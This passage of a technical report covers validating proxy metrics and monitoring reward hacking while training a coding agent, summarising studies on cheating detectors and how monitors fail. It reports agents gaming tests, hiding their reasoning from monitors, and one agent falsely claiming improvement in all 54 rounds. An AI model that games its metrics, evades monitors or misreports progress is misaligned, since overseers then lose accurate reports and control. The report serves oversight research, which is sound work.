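Here ρ is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the north star, and σ² is the variance of the proxy's true effects across experiments. The noise variance of the new estimate is v, which halves when the number of users doubles. The ratio increases with the proxy's agreement with the north star (the numerator) and decreases with its noise (the denominator).

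In a made-up example with two proxies, return visits have a ρ of 0.9, but their noise variance with a million users is 15σ². Clicks have a ρ of only 0.5 and a noise variance of σ².

| Users in the experiment | Q for return visits | Q for clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| 10 million | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| 100 million | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Clicks are the better proxy in the small experiment, and return visits are better in the larger ones, with the change at about 5 million users. A company that picked its proxy from small experiments would therefore be using the worse one in very large experiments.

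If effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, a proxy's estimate has the same sign as the true effect on the north star with probability 1/2 + arcsin(Q)/π. The best combination that Tripuraneni and colleagues found across 307 Google experiments had a Q of 0.302, which corresponds to the right sign about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This figure includes many experiments whose true effects are close to zero, where a wrong sign matters little. Still, even a good proxy may provide little information about a single small change.

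The north star metric is often available at the end of an experiment but too noisy to use alone. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) works out how to weight it against a proxy metric. In an application at Netflix, with clicks as the proxy and plays as the north star, the best rule used clicks alone when each group had fewer than about 2 million users. It gave clicks 52% of the weight at 5 million users per group and about 10% at 25 million.

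Chou's simulations also show that a company following the proxy alone launches a larger share of the changes that have no effect on the north star as its experiments grow. With his settings and a ρ of 0.8, that share works out at about 28% with 1,000 users per group and 45% with 20,000, although the significance test is supposed to allow only 5%. The share rises because a larger experiment measures the effect on the proxy more precisely, including the part unrelated to the north star. As experiments grow without limit, the share would approach half.

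### What a validated surrogate can't promise an optimiser

All these methods assume that the next intervention comes from the same population as the past ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues call this a strong assumption, though they found no significant evidence against it in their own data. It is reasonable while engineers keep testing similar kinds of ideas, but it fails once someone starts searching for interventions that raise the surrogate.

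Workshop participants gave the example of a team that knows from past experiments that changes that raised engagement on day 7 also raised it on day 60. If the team sends every user a notification on day 7, the surrogate, day-7 engagement, will rise, but the reason it used to predict day-60 engagement will be missing.

Schultzberg, a data scientist at Spotify, reports seeing this happen in *When Proxy Metrics Break*. Spotify's long-run goal is often to keep listeners, and a possible proxy is how many songs they mark as liked. In the experiments he describes, a team raised its proxy by 20% with changes designed to raise it, but the long-run metric barely moved. He gives no data, and the post advertises Spotify's software for running experiments, but his account fits the theory.

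A small model shows how a flawed surrogate can look good when validated on past changes. Suppose a product change can raise the surrogate in two ways, by making the music better (U) and by pushing people to press the like button (D). Its effect on the surrogate is U + D, but its effect on health is U − 0.2D, because unwanted likes clutter people's libraries. Past changes were mostly attempts to improve the music, so U had a standard deviation of 1 and D only 0.2. Across those changes, the effects on the surrogate and on health correlate at 0.97, and no realistic study could distinguish this surrogate from one without the flaw.

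Now an optimiser generates 1,000 changes in which D varies freely, with a standard deviation of 3, and keeps the one that raises the surrogate most. On average, this change raises the surrogate by 10.2, of which 1.0 comes from better music and 9.2 from pushing the button. The line from past experiments predicts that health will rise by nearly 10, but health falls by 0.8.

Schultzberg advises building features for the long-run goal and using the proxy only to check them. People can follow that advice, at least when their bonuses don't depend on the proxy. But a training algorithm can't if the proxy is its reward, because it reinforces whatever raises the proxy, whether or not the long-run outcome improves. If the software company trained its agent on how easily engineers make a follow-up change after a week, the 20 earlier versions would no longer be a fair sample of what the agent might do.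 The agent might learn to prepare the code for the usual follow-up changes and neglect everything else.

The company can still test the surrogate on the kind of intervention it will face. It could save copies of the agent at several stages of training on S, randomly assign projects to those copies and to the original agent, and wait to measure H. If the effect on H falls below the old prediction interval from some stage onwards, the surrogate is no longer valid at that amount of optimisation pressure. This test takes as long as H takes to appear, but the company needn't run it for every version of the agent. Sigerson and colleagues found broad agreement that a few long experiments are enough to evaluate a surrogate, though learning one from scratch takes many more.

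Zito and colleagues recommend keeping one group of users without any of the changes that the company launched based on the proxy. Comparing this group with other users shows whether the apparent gains added up to a real gain, so it both tests the proxy and monitors the changes after launch. Zito and colleagues also refit their own proxy every five or six months.

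## How can the divergence be tracked while optimisation is under way?

Keeping some users on the old product shows whether a company's changes helped, but only after launch. The software company has to decide at every checkpoint whether to continue training its agent, and test results alone aren't enough for that decision. It also needs audits, in which somebody assesses the health of the code by a slower and more trusted method. For example, an auditor could make a small follow-up change to code the agent wrote and record how long it takes. This measures only the part of long-run health that shows up quickly, and other methods are needed for harm that no audit can detect.

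### The procedure

The company can proceed as follows:

1. Before training, it has the original agent do a large random sample of jobs, and records the test score M and the audited health H for each. The means and standard deviations of this reference sample stay fixed from then on.
2. At each checkpoint, it draws fresh jobs at random from the same pool and has the new agent do them. The agent must never have trained on these jobs.
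3. Auditors assess H without knowing the test score or which checkpoint wrote the code. The company logs M and H separately, because a combined score can hide a fall in one behind a rise in the other.
4. The company computes five statistics and compares them with limits that it set before training.

The log should also record every change to the metric, since adding tests halfway through training changes what M measures. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposes a regularly updated document for this, which records what a system is optimising and the assumptions behind that choice.

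The first two of the five statistics are the changes in mean M and mean H since the reference sample, each divided by its reference standard deviation. The third is the first minus the second, which is the change in the standardised gap. The fourth is the slope of the line that best predicts H from M within the checkpoint's own jobs. The fifth is a measure of how well M and H agree on the highest-scoring cases, such as the share of the top tenth by M that are also in the top tenth by H.

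The table applies the first four to the three made-up checkpoints from the start of the report, where the reference standard deviation was 11.2 points for both M and H.

| Checkpoint | Change in mean M | Change in mean H | Change in gap | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.89 | +0.89 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| B | +1.79 | +0.45 | +1.34 | 0.8 |
| C | +1.79 | −0.89 | +2.68 | 0.8 |

At A, the slope shows that the relation between M and H has weakened. At B, the gap shows that M now overstates health. Only the change in mean H shows that health has fallen at C, so if the company can track only one statistic, it should track the change in mean H.

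Some growth in the gap is harmless. If M and H correlate at r and the company only selects among the same kinds of output, the expected gap is (1 − r) times the rise in M. When the agent wrote 100 versions of a feature and the developers kept the highest-scoring one, M rose by 2.51 standard deviations and H by 1.77, a gap of 0.74 without any cheating. At checkpoints B and C, selection alone would account for a gap of only 0.36.

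Agreement between M and H among the top scorers matters because best-of-n selection uses only those scorers. If M and H are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.71, about 47% of the top tenth by M will also be in the top tenth by H, compared with 10% by chance. A much lower share suggests heavy-tailed error that has little visible effect on most of the distribution.

However, a random sample of 160 jobs has only 16 in its top tenth. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) illustrates the same difficulty with a pool in which 2% of items are defective. A random sample of 100 contains about two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The usual remedy is to audit more of the rare cases and then weight the results to correct for the oversampling. Suppose the company audits 80 jobs from the top tenth, with an average health of 40, and 80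 from the rest, with an average of 60. The unweighted average is 50, but the top tenth should get only a tenth of the weight, so the correct average is 58.

### A training run with a known shortcut

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked a similar gap. They trained a small language model on scores from an AI judge and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contained a particular shortcut, such as praising itself. The judge's score without the bonus served as the clean reward. They marked the start of reward hacking as the first step where both the gap and the share of high-scoring answers with the shortcut passed set thresholds. Because the thresholds are arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs and used the most common starting step.

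The shortcut took hold in six of eight runs, between step 68 and step 478. Shortcuts that were about as common in good answers as in bad ones early in training took hold by step 116, while the two most often missing from good answers took at least 460 steps. So a shortcut that often appears in good answers deserves early attention, even though it looks harmless at that stage.

The gap in this experiment is half the share of answers that earned the bonus, so it can grow without any loss of quality. An alarm based on the gap would have sounded in all six runs, but the final model did worse than the original on a benchmark for the same kind of task in only four. In the other two it did slightly better than the original, though not as well as a model trained without the bonus.

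### How a correlation can mislead

Many monitoring schemes instead track the correlation between M and H, which can fall when nothing is wrong. Suppose again that M is health plus independent noise of equal size, so that M and H correlate at 0.71. If the company audits only the tenth of outputs with the highest M, the correlation in that group is about 0.38, even though nobody has gamed the metric. The correlation is lower because these outputs differ little in M, so noise accounts for more of the remaining variation, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

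Training can also restrict the range of M. Once an agent passes nearly every test on every job, M hardly varies, so its correlation with anything else will tend to be low.

The slope doesn't have this problem. In the example it is 0.5 both in the whole population and in the top tenth. If the relation is linear with constant scatter, the company can also correct the correlation. Let r′ be the correlation in the restricted group and u the standard deviation of M there divided by its standard deviation in the whole population. Then

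r = r′ / √( r′² + u²(1 − r′²) ).

With r′ = 0.38 and u = 0.41, this gives back 0.71.

Pooling different tasks can inflate a correlation. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested an AI judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. The judge's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the pooled correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. Picking the highest-scoring answer achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. Coarse scoring was part of the problem, as the judge gave equal scores in 67% of comparisons. In a related test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement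 from about 21% to 61%.

Pooling checkpoints can even reverse the sign of the correlation. In the earlier example, combining the starting agent's jobs with C's lowered the correlation from 0.8 to 0.27. If C's code had scored another 20 points lower on health for every job, the pooled correlation would have been −0.18. The company should therefore compute the correlation separately for each checkpoint and type of task, and compare checkpoints by their means.

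Even then, a correlation does not change when health falls by the same amount on every job, as at checkpoint C, so the means still need checking when the correlation is stable.

### How many audits it takes

Correlations are also expensive to monitor. To compare two of them, statisticians usually apply Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ ln[ (1 + r) / (1 − r) ],

because z is roughly normal with variance 1/(n − 3), where n is the number of cases. A correlation of 0.7 becomes 0.867 and one of 0.5 becomes 0.549. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference of 0.318 at the usual 5% significance level, each window (the reference sample and the later checkpoint) needs

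n = 3 + 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.318² ≈ 160.

With 50 cases in each window, the chance is only about one in three. Telling 0.7 from 0.6 takes about 520 in each.

The same 160 cases would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mean health of 0.31 standard deviations. At checkpoint C, health had fallen by 0.89 standard deviations, and about 20 cases in each window would usually be enough to detect a fall that large. Many serious failures would therefore be detectable from mean health long before there were enough cases to establish that the correlation had changed.

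### Combining a few audits with many cheap scores

The company can often get more out of its audits by adding a cheap indicator I, such as an AI judge's rating of how readable the code is. It can compute I for every output, but I may be biased. Prediction-powered inference uses the audited cases to estimate that bias and subtract it:

estimate of mean H = w · (average I over all outputs) + average of (H − w · I) over the audited outputs.

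Suppose the judge's ratings average 70 over 10,000 outputs. On the 160 that auditors have assessed, the ratings average 72 and H averages 60, so the judge overrated those outputs by 12 points on average. With w = 1, correcting for this gives an estimated mean health of 70 + (60 − 72) = 58.

The estimate is correct on average, however inaccurate the judge is, if auditors draw their cases at random from the current checkpoint. Bias measured at an earlier checkpoint can't be reused, because the agent may since have learned to write what the judge scores highly. The weight w must be set using earlier data, because tuning it on the current audits could also bias the estimate.

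A better judge makes the estimate more precise. With far more outputs than audits and the best choice of w, the variance is about 1 − ρ² times what the audits alone would give, where ρ is the correlation between I and H. With the judge, 160 audits give the same precision as about 440 audits alone at ρ = 0.8, but only about 210 at ρ = 0.5. If optimisation destroys the judge's correlation with health, the estimate is only as precise as one from the audits alone.

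### Repeated looks and sequential alarms

Testing at every checkpoint makes a false alarm more likely. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, handles this by adding up evidence over time. At each checkpoint t, let d be the amount by which average audited health falls short of the reference mean, measured in standard errors. Then

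C(t) = max( 0, C(t − 1) + d − 0.5 ),

with an alarm when C passes 5. Subtracting 0.5 keeps small random shortfalls from building up, and the floor of zero prevents a long run of good results from hiding a later decline. If health is steady, false alarms come about 930 checkpoints apart on average. With 40 audits per checkpoint, a lasting fall of 0.16 standard deviations is one standard error, and the chart takes about 10 checkpoints to detect it. A fall of half a standard deviation usually takes two.

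Those figures assume that the company knows the reference mean exactly. If it estimated the mean from 160 cases and the estimate was one standard error too high, false alarms would come about every 38 checkpoints. If it used 1,000 cases and the estimate was again one standard error too high, they would come about every 200 checkpoints. That's why the reference sample needs to be much larger than any later one.

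*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines prediction-powered inference with a stricter alarm. The method computes a lower limit on a model's average error rate since deployment, which holds at all times simultaneously, and an upper limit on its error rate before deployment. The alarm sounds when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm then stays below a level set in advance, regardless of the quality of the model-predicted labels.

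The guarantee delays the alarm. In one test, a small language model answered questions that became harder at step 200, and the monitor received one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. The model's average error rate passed the limit at step 280, but the alarm sounded at about step 500, compared with about 530 for a monitor that used only the true labels. The permitted false-alarm probability was 25%, which is already generous. The average time to alarm fell from 509 steps with the weakest labelling model to 450 with the strongest.

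Averaging over the whole history causes part of the delay, because good early results offset bad later ones. A CUSUM seems more suitable for a training run that might go wrong suddenly, though it controls only the average time between false alarms.

Companies could also audit more often when reward hacking is likely. *SimHack* (2026) describes a simulator that forecasts, before a training run begins, when reward hacking will become detectable. Across 33 training setups, its median error was 11.3% of the true onset time. The paper also reports that giving a model easy problems before hard ones made hacking worse.

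### Guardrails and stopping rules

A guardrail metric is an indicator that the company isn't trying to improve but won't allow to get much worse. Teams often treat a guardrail as intact if its decline isn't statistically significant, which rewards them for collecting little data. Suppose 50 audits before training and 50 after show a fall in health of 0.15 standard deviations. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.54 to a rise of 0.24, so the fall isn't significant, but the data are compatible with serious damage.

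A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof by requiring evidence that health hasn't fallen too far. The company first sets a margin, the largest loss it would accept, and continues only if the whole interval for the change in health lies above that loss. With a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, the example fails. If health hasn't changed at all, the company needs about 390 audits in each window for an 80% chance of passing, or about 140 if it also has an easily measured indicator with a correlation of 0.8 with the audit results.

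The company has to compare each checkpoint with the original reference sample. If it compares each one with the previous checkpoint, it could accept ten successive losses of 0.2 standard deviations while health falls by two standard deviations in total.

A stopping rule should reflect how often alarms are false and the consequences of false alarms. Suppose health has fallen at one checkpoint in 50, and that an audit detects a real fall 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. Then only about a quarter of alarms are real. If the company pauses after an alarm and repeats the audit on fresh jobs, a second alarm is real about 84% of the time. But requiring two alarms lowers the chance of catching a real fall from 80% to 64%.

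Whether to stop at the first alarm or wait for a second depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If continuing after a real fall does ten times as much harm as stopping needlessly, stopping is worthwhile whenever the probability of a real fall exceeds 1 in 11, and a single alarm is enough. If a needless stop wastes weeks of computing and the company can easily return to an earlier checkpoint, it makes sense to wait for the second alarm.

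Researchers' definitions of a failed run are a poor guide to when to stop one. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) counts a model as reward hacking once answers that exploit a loophole outnumber correct ones, or once the share of correct answers drops below half the original model's. These thresholds are clear enough for classifying finished experiments, but a company that waited for either would stop the run far too late.

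### How accurate are automatic detectors?

A company can look for signs of cheating in the record of an agent's actions instead of measuring system health. Several recent studies report widely varying error rates for this kind of detection.

In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small detector on records of agents working at a computer terminal. They compared it with published results for AI judges, at a threshold where 5% of honest runs trigger an alarm.

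| Detector | What it reads | Cheating runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges | Actions and written reasoning | 62% |
| AI judges | Actions only | 44% |
| Small detector | Actions and written reasoning | 83% |
| Small detector | Reasoning removed after training | 9% |
| Small detector, retrained | Actions only | 23% |

On the same test cases, the small detector scored 83% to a judge's 71%, and Belenky and colleagues roughly estimate that it costs thousands of times less. But both kinds of detector depend heavily on the agent's written reasoning, which an agent could learn to make look innocent. The cheating agents had also been instructed to cheat. Although the researchers removed references to those instructions, agents that cheat unprompted may behave differently.

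*BenchShield* (2026) gave a language model the task, the record of the agent's actions and the result, and asked it whether the agent had cheated. The model did worse than chance, missing 65% of the cheating runs and flagging 62.5% of the honest ones. It had no access to the computer's own logs or to records of what had determined the reward, which is the kind of evidence people needed to label the cases.

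*RH-Detect* (2026) combines several collections of cases. Its best detector scored a cheating run higher than an honest one 96% of the time. But the four strongest judges were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on the two collections with long records of tool use, which most resemble the work of a coding agent.

*EvilGenie* (2025) found that hidden tests and AI judges both help to detect cheating by programming agents, and that hidden tests could serve as a first filter that takes few resources. Hidden tests aren't foolproof, though. Some agents cheated and still failed the visible tests, so a company that inspects only successful runs would miss that cheating.

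Wang and colleagues tested whether detectors could identify when cheating began from training logs, without access to the clean reward. Two monitors that judged each step separately missed the cheating in three of the six runs. The best system, an AI agent that compared early answers with late ones, detected it in all six and was off by an average of 20 steps. The shortcut took hold in all six runs, so the test could not measure false alarms in runs without cheating.

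Even a good detector is unreliable about individual cases when cheating is rare. If 1% of runs involve cheating, a detector that catches 83% of them and flags 5% of honest runs will be right about only one flag in seven. It can still track the overall rate:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

If 9% of runs trigger a flag, the company estimates that 5% involve cheating. But if the agent has learned to hide its reasoning and the detection rate has dropped to 44%, the same 9% flag rate means that 10% of runs involve cheating. The company therefore has to keep remeasuring the error rates on audited cases, as it does with any other easily measured indicator.

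### When the indicator follows the metric

The legal-reasoning study, *Better Call Reward*, shows how completely a diagnostic can fail. It rewarded a model for citations, legal terms and length, and accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 50% to 7%. This was mainly because answers were missing: the share of responses that gave an answer in the required form fell from 90% to 11%, as the model often hit the length limit before reaching its final line. Among the roughly 35 responses that included an answer, 66% were correct, compared with 56% before training. The model may therefore have kept much of its ability, but 35 responses from one training run are too few to be sure.

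The researchers built a diagnostic, the Confidence Theater Score, to measure how much a response looked like a lawyer's work. It used the same three features as the reward, but in practice it depended almost entirely on length. Before training, scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. Afterwards, nearly every response scored close to 0.99, and almost none contained a correct answer. The rise in scores might have served as a warning, but the researchers could no longer use the score to tell good responses from bad ones.

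Other diagnostics in the study had different faults. A check on the form of citations didn't look up cases in a database, so it passed all 12 case names that the researchers extracted after training, including a suspicious one that appeared five times. The correlation between reward and correctness stayed near zero throughout, so it had no earlier, higher value to fall from. Another measure subtracted the gain in correctness from the gain in reward, after calibrating the two on the first tenth of training. This calibration assumed that they moved together during that period, but accuracy was already falling.

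Even the record of correctness was misleading, because it scored a right answer as 1, a wrong one as −1 and no answer as 0. The average fell only from about 0.10 for the original model to about 0.03 for the trained one, although most of the correct answers had disappeared. A company should therefore decide beforehand how its health measure treats missing results, and log their number separately.

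To be independent of the metric, an indicator must above all have errors that don't rise with the metric's errors. In the earlier example of choosing the best of 100 versions, M and H are on the same scale and M overstates health by an average of 1.77. An indicator with independent errors would reveal the whole discrepancy. If the indicator's errors are as large as the metric's and correlate with them at 0.5, it will also overstate health, by an average of 0.89, and will reveal only half the discrepancy. Two AI judges built on similar models may well share errors in this way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

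The source of the indicator's information also matters. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026), an agent edited a website to win more sign-ups from simulated users. It reported an improvement in all 54 rounds, but in 56% of them sign-ups stayed the same or fell. A stronger model that read the files, the changes and its own past decisions did little better as a judge. Of the changes it accepted, 44% had reduced sign-ups, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On another task, where the files showed whether the agent had succeeded, the same judge accepted no false progress.

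Park and Choi conclude that a better judge can't make up for missing information about the outside world. Their evidence is preliminary, and the simulated users followed a formula hidden from the judge, so real users might have agreed with the judge more often. Still, the comparison between the two tasks supports their explanation. For the software company, this is a reason to prefer audits in which somebody changes the code over audits in which somebody reads it and gives an opinion.

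An indicator can also lose its independence through use. *hacktrace* points out that training against a monitor changes the behaviour the monitor has to detect. Watching for one symptom at a time, such as excessive length, has a similar weakness. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls that approach unsustainable. The company should keep at least one measure of health out of the reward, and replace that measure if it has to be added to the reward.

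Using audits to choose among checkpoints mildly optimises for the audit result. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally healthy and the company audits 160 jobs from each. The checkpoint with the best result will look about 0.15 standard deviations healthier than it is, by chance. Before releasing it, the company should audit it again on new jobs and use only the second result.

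## What can be measured when the harm itself cannot be observed?

An audit works when somebody can assess health within hours or days. Some harm appears much later, in too few cases for an ordinary audit to catch, or among people who have stopped using the product. The company can only infer this latent harm from indicators, which it can't check against the harm in the usual way.

### The limits on a third correlation

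Positive correlations don't chain together, as the example of test results and complexity scores at the start of the report showed. Suppose test results (M) correlate at a with readability ratings (I), and an older study found that such ratings correlate at b with how easily people could change a program a year later (H). The correlation between M and H can then lie anywhere within

ab ± √( (1 − a²)(1 − b²) ).

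With a = b = 0.7, this range runs from −0.02 to 1.

*When is correlation transitive* gives a short proof. If all three quantities are scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, M is a × I plus a remainder uncorrelated with I, and H is b × I plus another remainder uncorrelated with I. The correlation between M and H is the sum of ab, which comes from the parts that involve I, and c × √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)), where c is the correlation between the remainders. Neither study measured c, which can be anything from −1 to 1.

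For three quantities picked at random, in a precise geometrical sense, c averages zero and the best guess for the correlation between M and H is ab, or 0.49. But a metric under optimisation pressure is not picked at random, and c could well be negative, because among programs with the same readability rating, those with the best test results may be the ones in which the agent wrote special cases for the test inputs. If the company had good reason to believe that c lies between −0.2 and 0.2, the correlation between M and H would lie between 0.39 and 0.59.

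Without such a reason, a and b have to be very high. *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies* (Safer and Watson, 2008) shows how strong two correlations must be to guarantee a given level for the third. Two equal correlations must each reach 0.87 to guarantee that the third is at least 0.5. Both must also hold in the same population, but the older study probably rated code written by people.

Even if M and H are unrelated among programs with equal readability, the signs of their correlations with readability may not determine the sign of the correlation between them. *Qualitative Evaluation of Associations by the Transitivity of the Association Signs* (2014) shows that this can happen when the relations aren't linear. Suppose equal numbers of programs have low, medium and high readability, with test scores of 60, 90 and 70 and health of 50, 40 and 60, respectively. Readability correlates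 at 0.33 with test scores and at 0.50 with health, yet test scores and health correlate at −0.65.

This can happen in real data too. Good Morning America describes an analysis of New York Yankees players in which triples correlated positively with base hits, and base hits with home runs, but triples did not correlate positively with home runs.

### Noise that looks like decorrelation

An indicator's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between the things it measures. The rest is noise. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the standard formula for what noise does to a correlation:

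observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

Suppose the metric contains no noise and its true correlation with harm is −0.6. Its correlation with a harm indicator will be −0.42 if the indicator's reliability is 0.5, and −0.27 if it is 0.2. If the indicator gets noisier during training, the company will think the metric is losing its relation to harm.

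A narrower range of health has the same effect, as a narrower range of M did earlier. Reliability is T/(T + N), where T is the variance of the true differences and N is the variance of the noise. If both are 1, reliability is 0.5. If training makes the agent's programs more alike and halves the standard deviation of their true differences, T falls to 0.25 and reliability to 0.2. So the company should measure reliability again at each checkpoint, for example by having two auditors assess the same programs independently.

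If the company knows the reliabilities of both measures, it can recover the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) lists three assumptions behind this correction: the noise averages zero for every item, the errors in the two measures are independent, and no repetition of the measurement shifts every item at once.

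The assumption most likely to fail here is that the errors are independent. If the same AI judge supplies part of the metric and rates readability, its mistakes enter both and can raise the observed correlation, which the correction then raises further. Collecting more data doesn't help. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* (Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde, 2020) gives the example of a mistake in preparing a laboratory sample, which can affect the readings for every substance in it.

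Even when the assumptions hold, the correction is unstable if the reliabilities are low or poorly known. In a simulation with realistic values for psychological tests, *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks* reports corrected correlations between 0.38 and 1.72 when the true value was 0.80. Li and Ni applied the correction to two scores of how difficult training images are for a neural network. In 70 of 100 image classes, it gave impossible correlations, with absolute values above 1, the largest about 24,000.

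Their own rule corrects only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then divides by the upper ends of the reliabilities' confidence intervals. This keeps the result within bounds. In a simulation with 500 items, it reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 without correction to 0.048.

*Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* gives a standard error that includes the uncertainty in the reliabilities. Suppose the company has 160 audits and has estimated its indicator's reliability with a standard error of 0.1. If the reliability is 0.5, the corrected correlation in the example is −0.6, with a 95% interval from −0.81 to −0.39. If the reliability is 0.2, the interval runs from −1.04 to −0.16, which includes impossible values and is too wide to be of much use. The company would then do better to take more measurements, since averaging four independent ratings of each program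 would raise the reliability from 0.2 to 0.5.

Which test conditions to average over is partly a matter of judgement. Li and Ni found that, for every language model they tested, a single way of wording and ordering multiple-choice questions measured the questions' difficulty with a reliability of at most 0.65, which is a reason to average results over several ways. But one model beat another by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt contained no worked examples, and lost by 16.6 points when it contained two. Averaging those conditions would hide a real reversal, so a company that uses an AI judge to compare checkpoints should report such conditions separately.

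An AI judge that errs at random is also harder to correct than one that is consistently too generous. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) compares AI and human ratings of replies in mental-health conversations. On safety-critical qualities, the AI judges showed little bias but poor reliability. A developer could use them to estimate the average safety of the replies and still not know which replies were dangerous.

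### Harm too rare to count

If reviewers find no harm in 1,000 random cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, about 5% of such samples would contain no harmful case. More generally, the 95% upper limit after n harmless cases is about 3/n. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If that is right, about half of random samples of 1,000 weekly users would include nobody with such signs.

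Companies therefore run an automatic detector on everything and count what it flags. The equation in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) relates the share of cases flagged to the true rate:

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. The table uses a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%.

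| True rate of harm | Flag rate | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.08% | 7.4% |
| 0.2% | 1.16% | 13.8% |

Harm has doubled, but the flag rate has risen by only about 7%, because nearly all flags are false alarms. The company would need about 280,000 cases in each period for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Even then, a fall in specificity from 99% to 98.92% would produce the same rise with no increase in harm.

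The last column suggests a more efficient method, which is to have people review the flagged cases. The share they confirm as real nearly doubles between periods, and reviewing about 360 flagged cases in each period gives the same 80% chance of detecting that change. This works only for harm that the detector recognises. Reviewers also need to read a random sample of unflagged cases, although a sample of any practical size can rule out only a large amount of missed harm.

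Sensitivity is the hardest of these numbers to measure because it requires known cases of harm. If 0.1% of cases are harmful, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 random cases to find 100 harmful ones. The company could plant 100 artificial cases instead, but these may be easier to spot than real ones.

The Rogan–Gladen estimator, the correction given earlier for cheating detectors, solves this equation for the true rate. It divides by J, the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate, so an error in the false-alarm rate distorts the estimate more as J shrinks. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimates can be badly biased when developers measure a judge's error rates on one model and reuse them for another.

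When harm is rare, the bias can be serious even if the detector is good. Suppose the false-alarm rate was 1% for the old agent but is 1.2% for the new one, because its harmless outputs look slightly more suspicious. If the new agent's true rate of harm is 0.1%, using the old false-alarm rate gives an estimate of 0.35%.

Small calibration samples cause a similar problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) studies whether products recommended by AI models exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, it estimated specificity from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

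*Noisy but Valid* (2026) addresses the simpler question of whether the harm rate exceeds a limit. It converts that limit into a limit on the flag rate. With the detector in the table, a 0.2% limit on harm becomes a 1.16% limit on flags. The result still depends on error rates estimated from a small labelled sample.

No correction can help if the detector never flags anything. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's AI agent, which takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them.

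The system's AI judge had recorded many such problems, with notes about suspected bugs in 57% of 220 conversations. But its scoring form covered only the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about the shopping cart or order confirmation under brand voice. The gate didn't use those scores, and failed a conversation only for an operational fault or a broken hard-coded check. The samples are small and come from one product, but a developer who sees a harm rate of zero should first check whether the system can report harm.

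### Harm that is missing from the records

More data won't help if the records leave out the people or places where harm occurs. US health systems use a commercial algorithm to choose which patients with complex needs get extra care. Health need is hard to define and measure, so the algorithm predicts future healthcare costs instead. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

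Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the algorithm automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment. At that percentile, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Checking predictions against costs would not have revealed this gap, because the score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Cost and need correlate strongly, but Black patients received less treatment for the same illnesses and therefore cost less.

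Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They worked with the manufacturer to try a new target that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions, which reduced one measure of the bias by 86%.

The researchers could detect the problem because they had records of illness as well as cost. The illness records may be biased in the same direction as the cost records, because people who see doctors less often have more undiagnosed illness. The true gap in health could therefore be larger than the measured one.

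Fishery managers cannot directly observe how many fish are in a stock, so they often judge it by the catch rate, the amount caught for a given amount of fishing. During the 1980s, commercial catch rates for northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador stayed high while the stock declined, and assessments that relied on them overestimated how many fish were left. The decline later became obvious, and Canada closed the fishery in 1992.

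The catch rate was misleading because fishing crews don't search the sea at random. Suppose a cod stock fills 100 areas and shrinks by disappearing from one area after another. As long as crews can find the remaining areas, they can catch as much per hour in the last ten as they once did in all 100.

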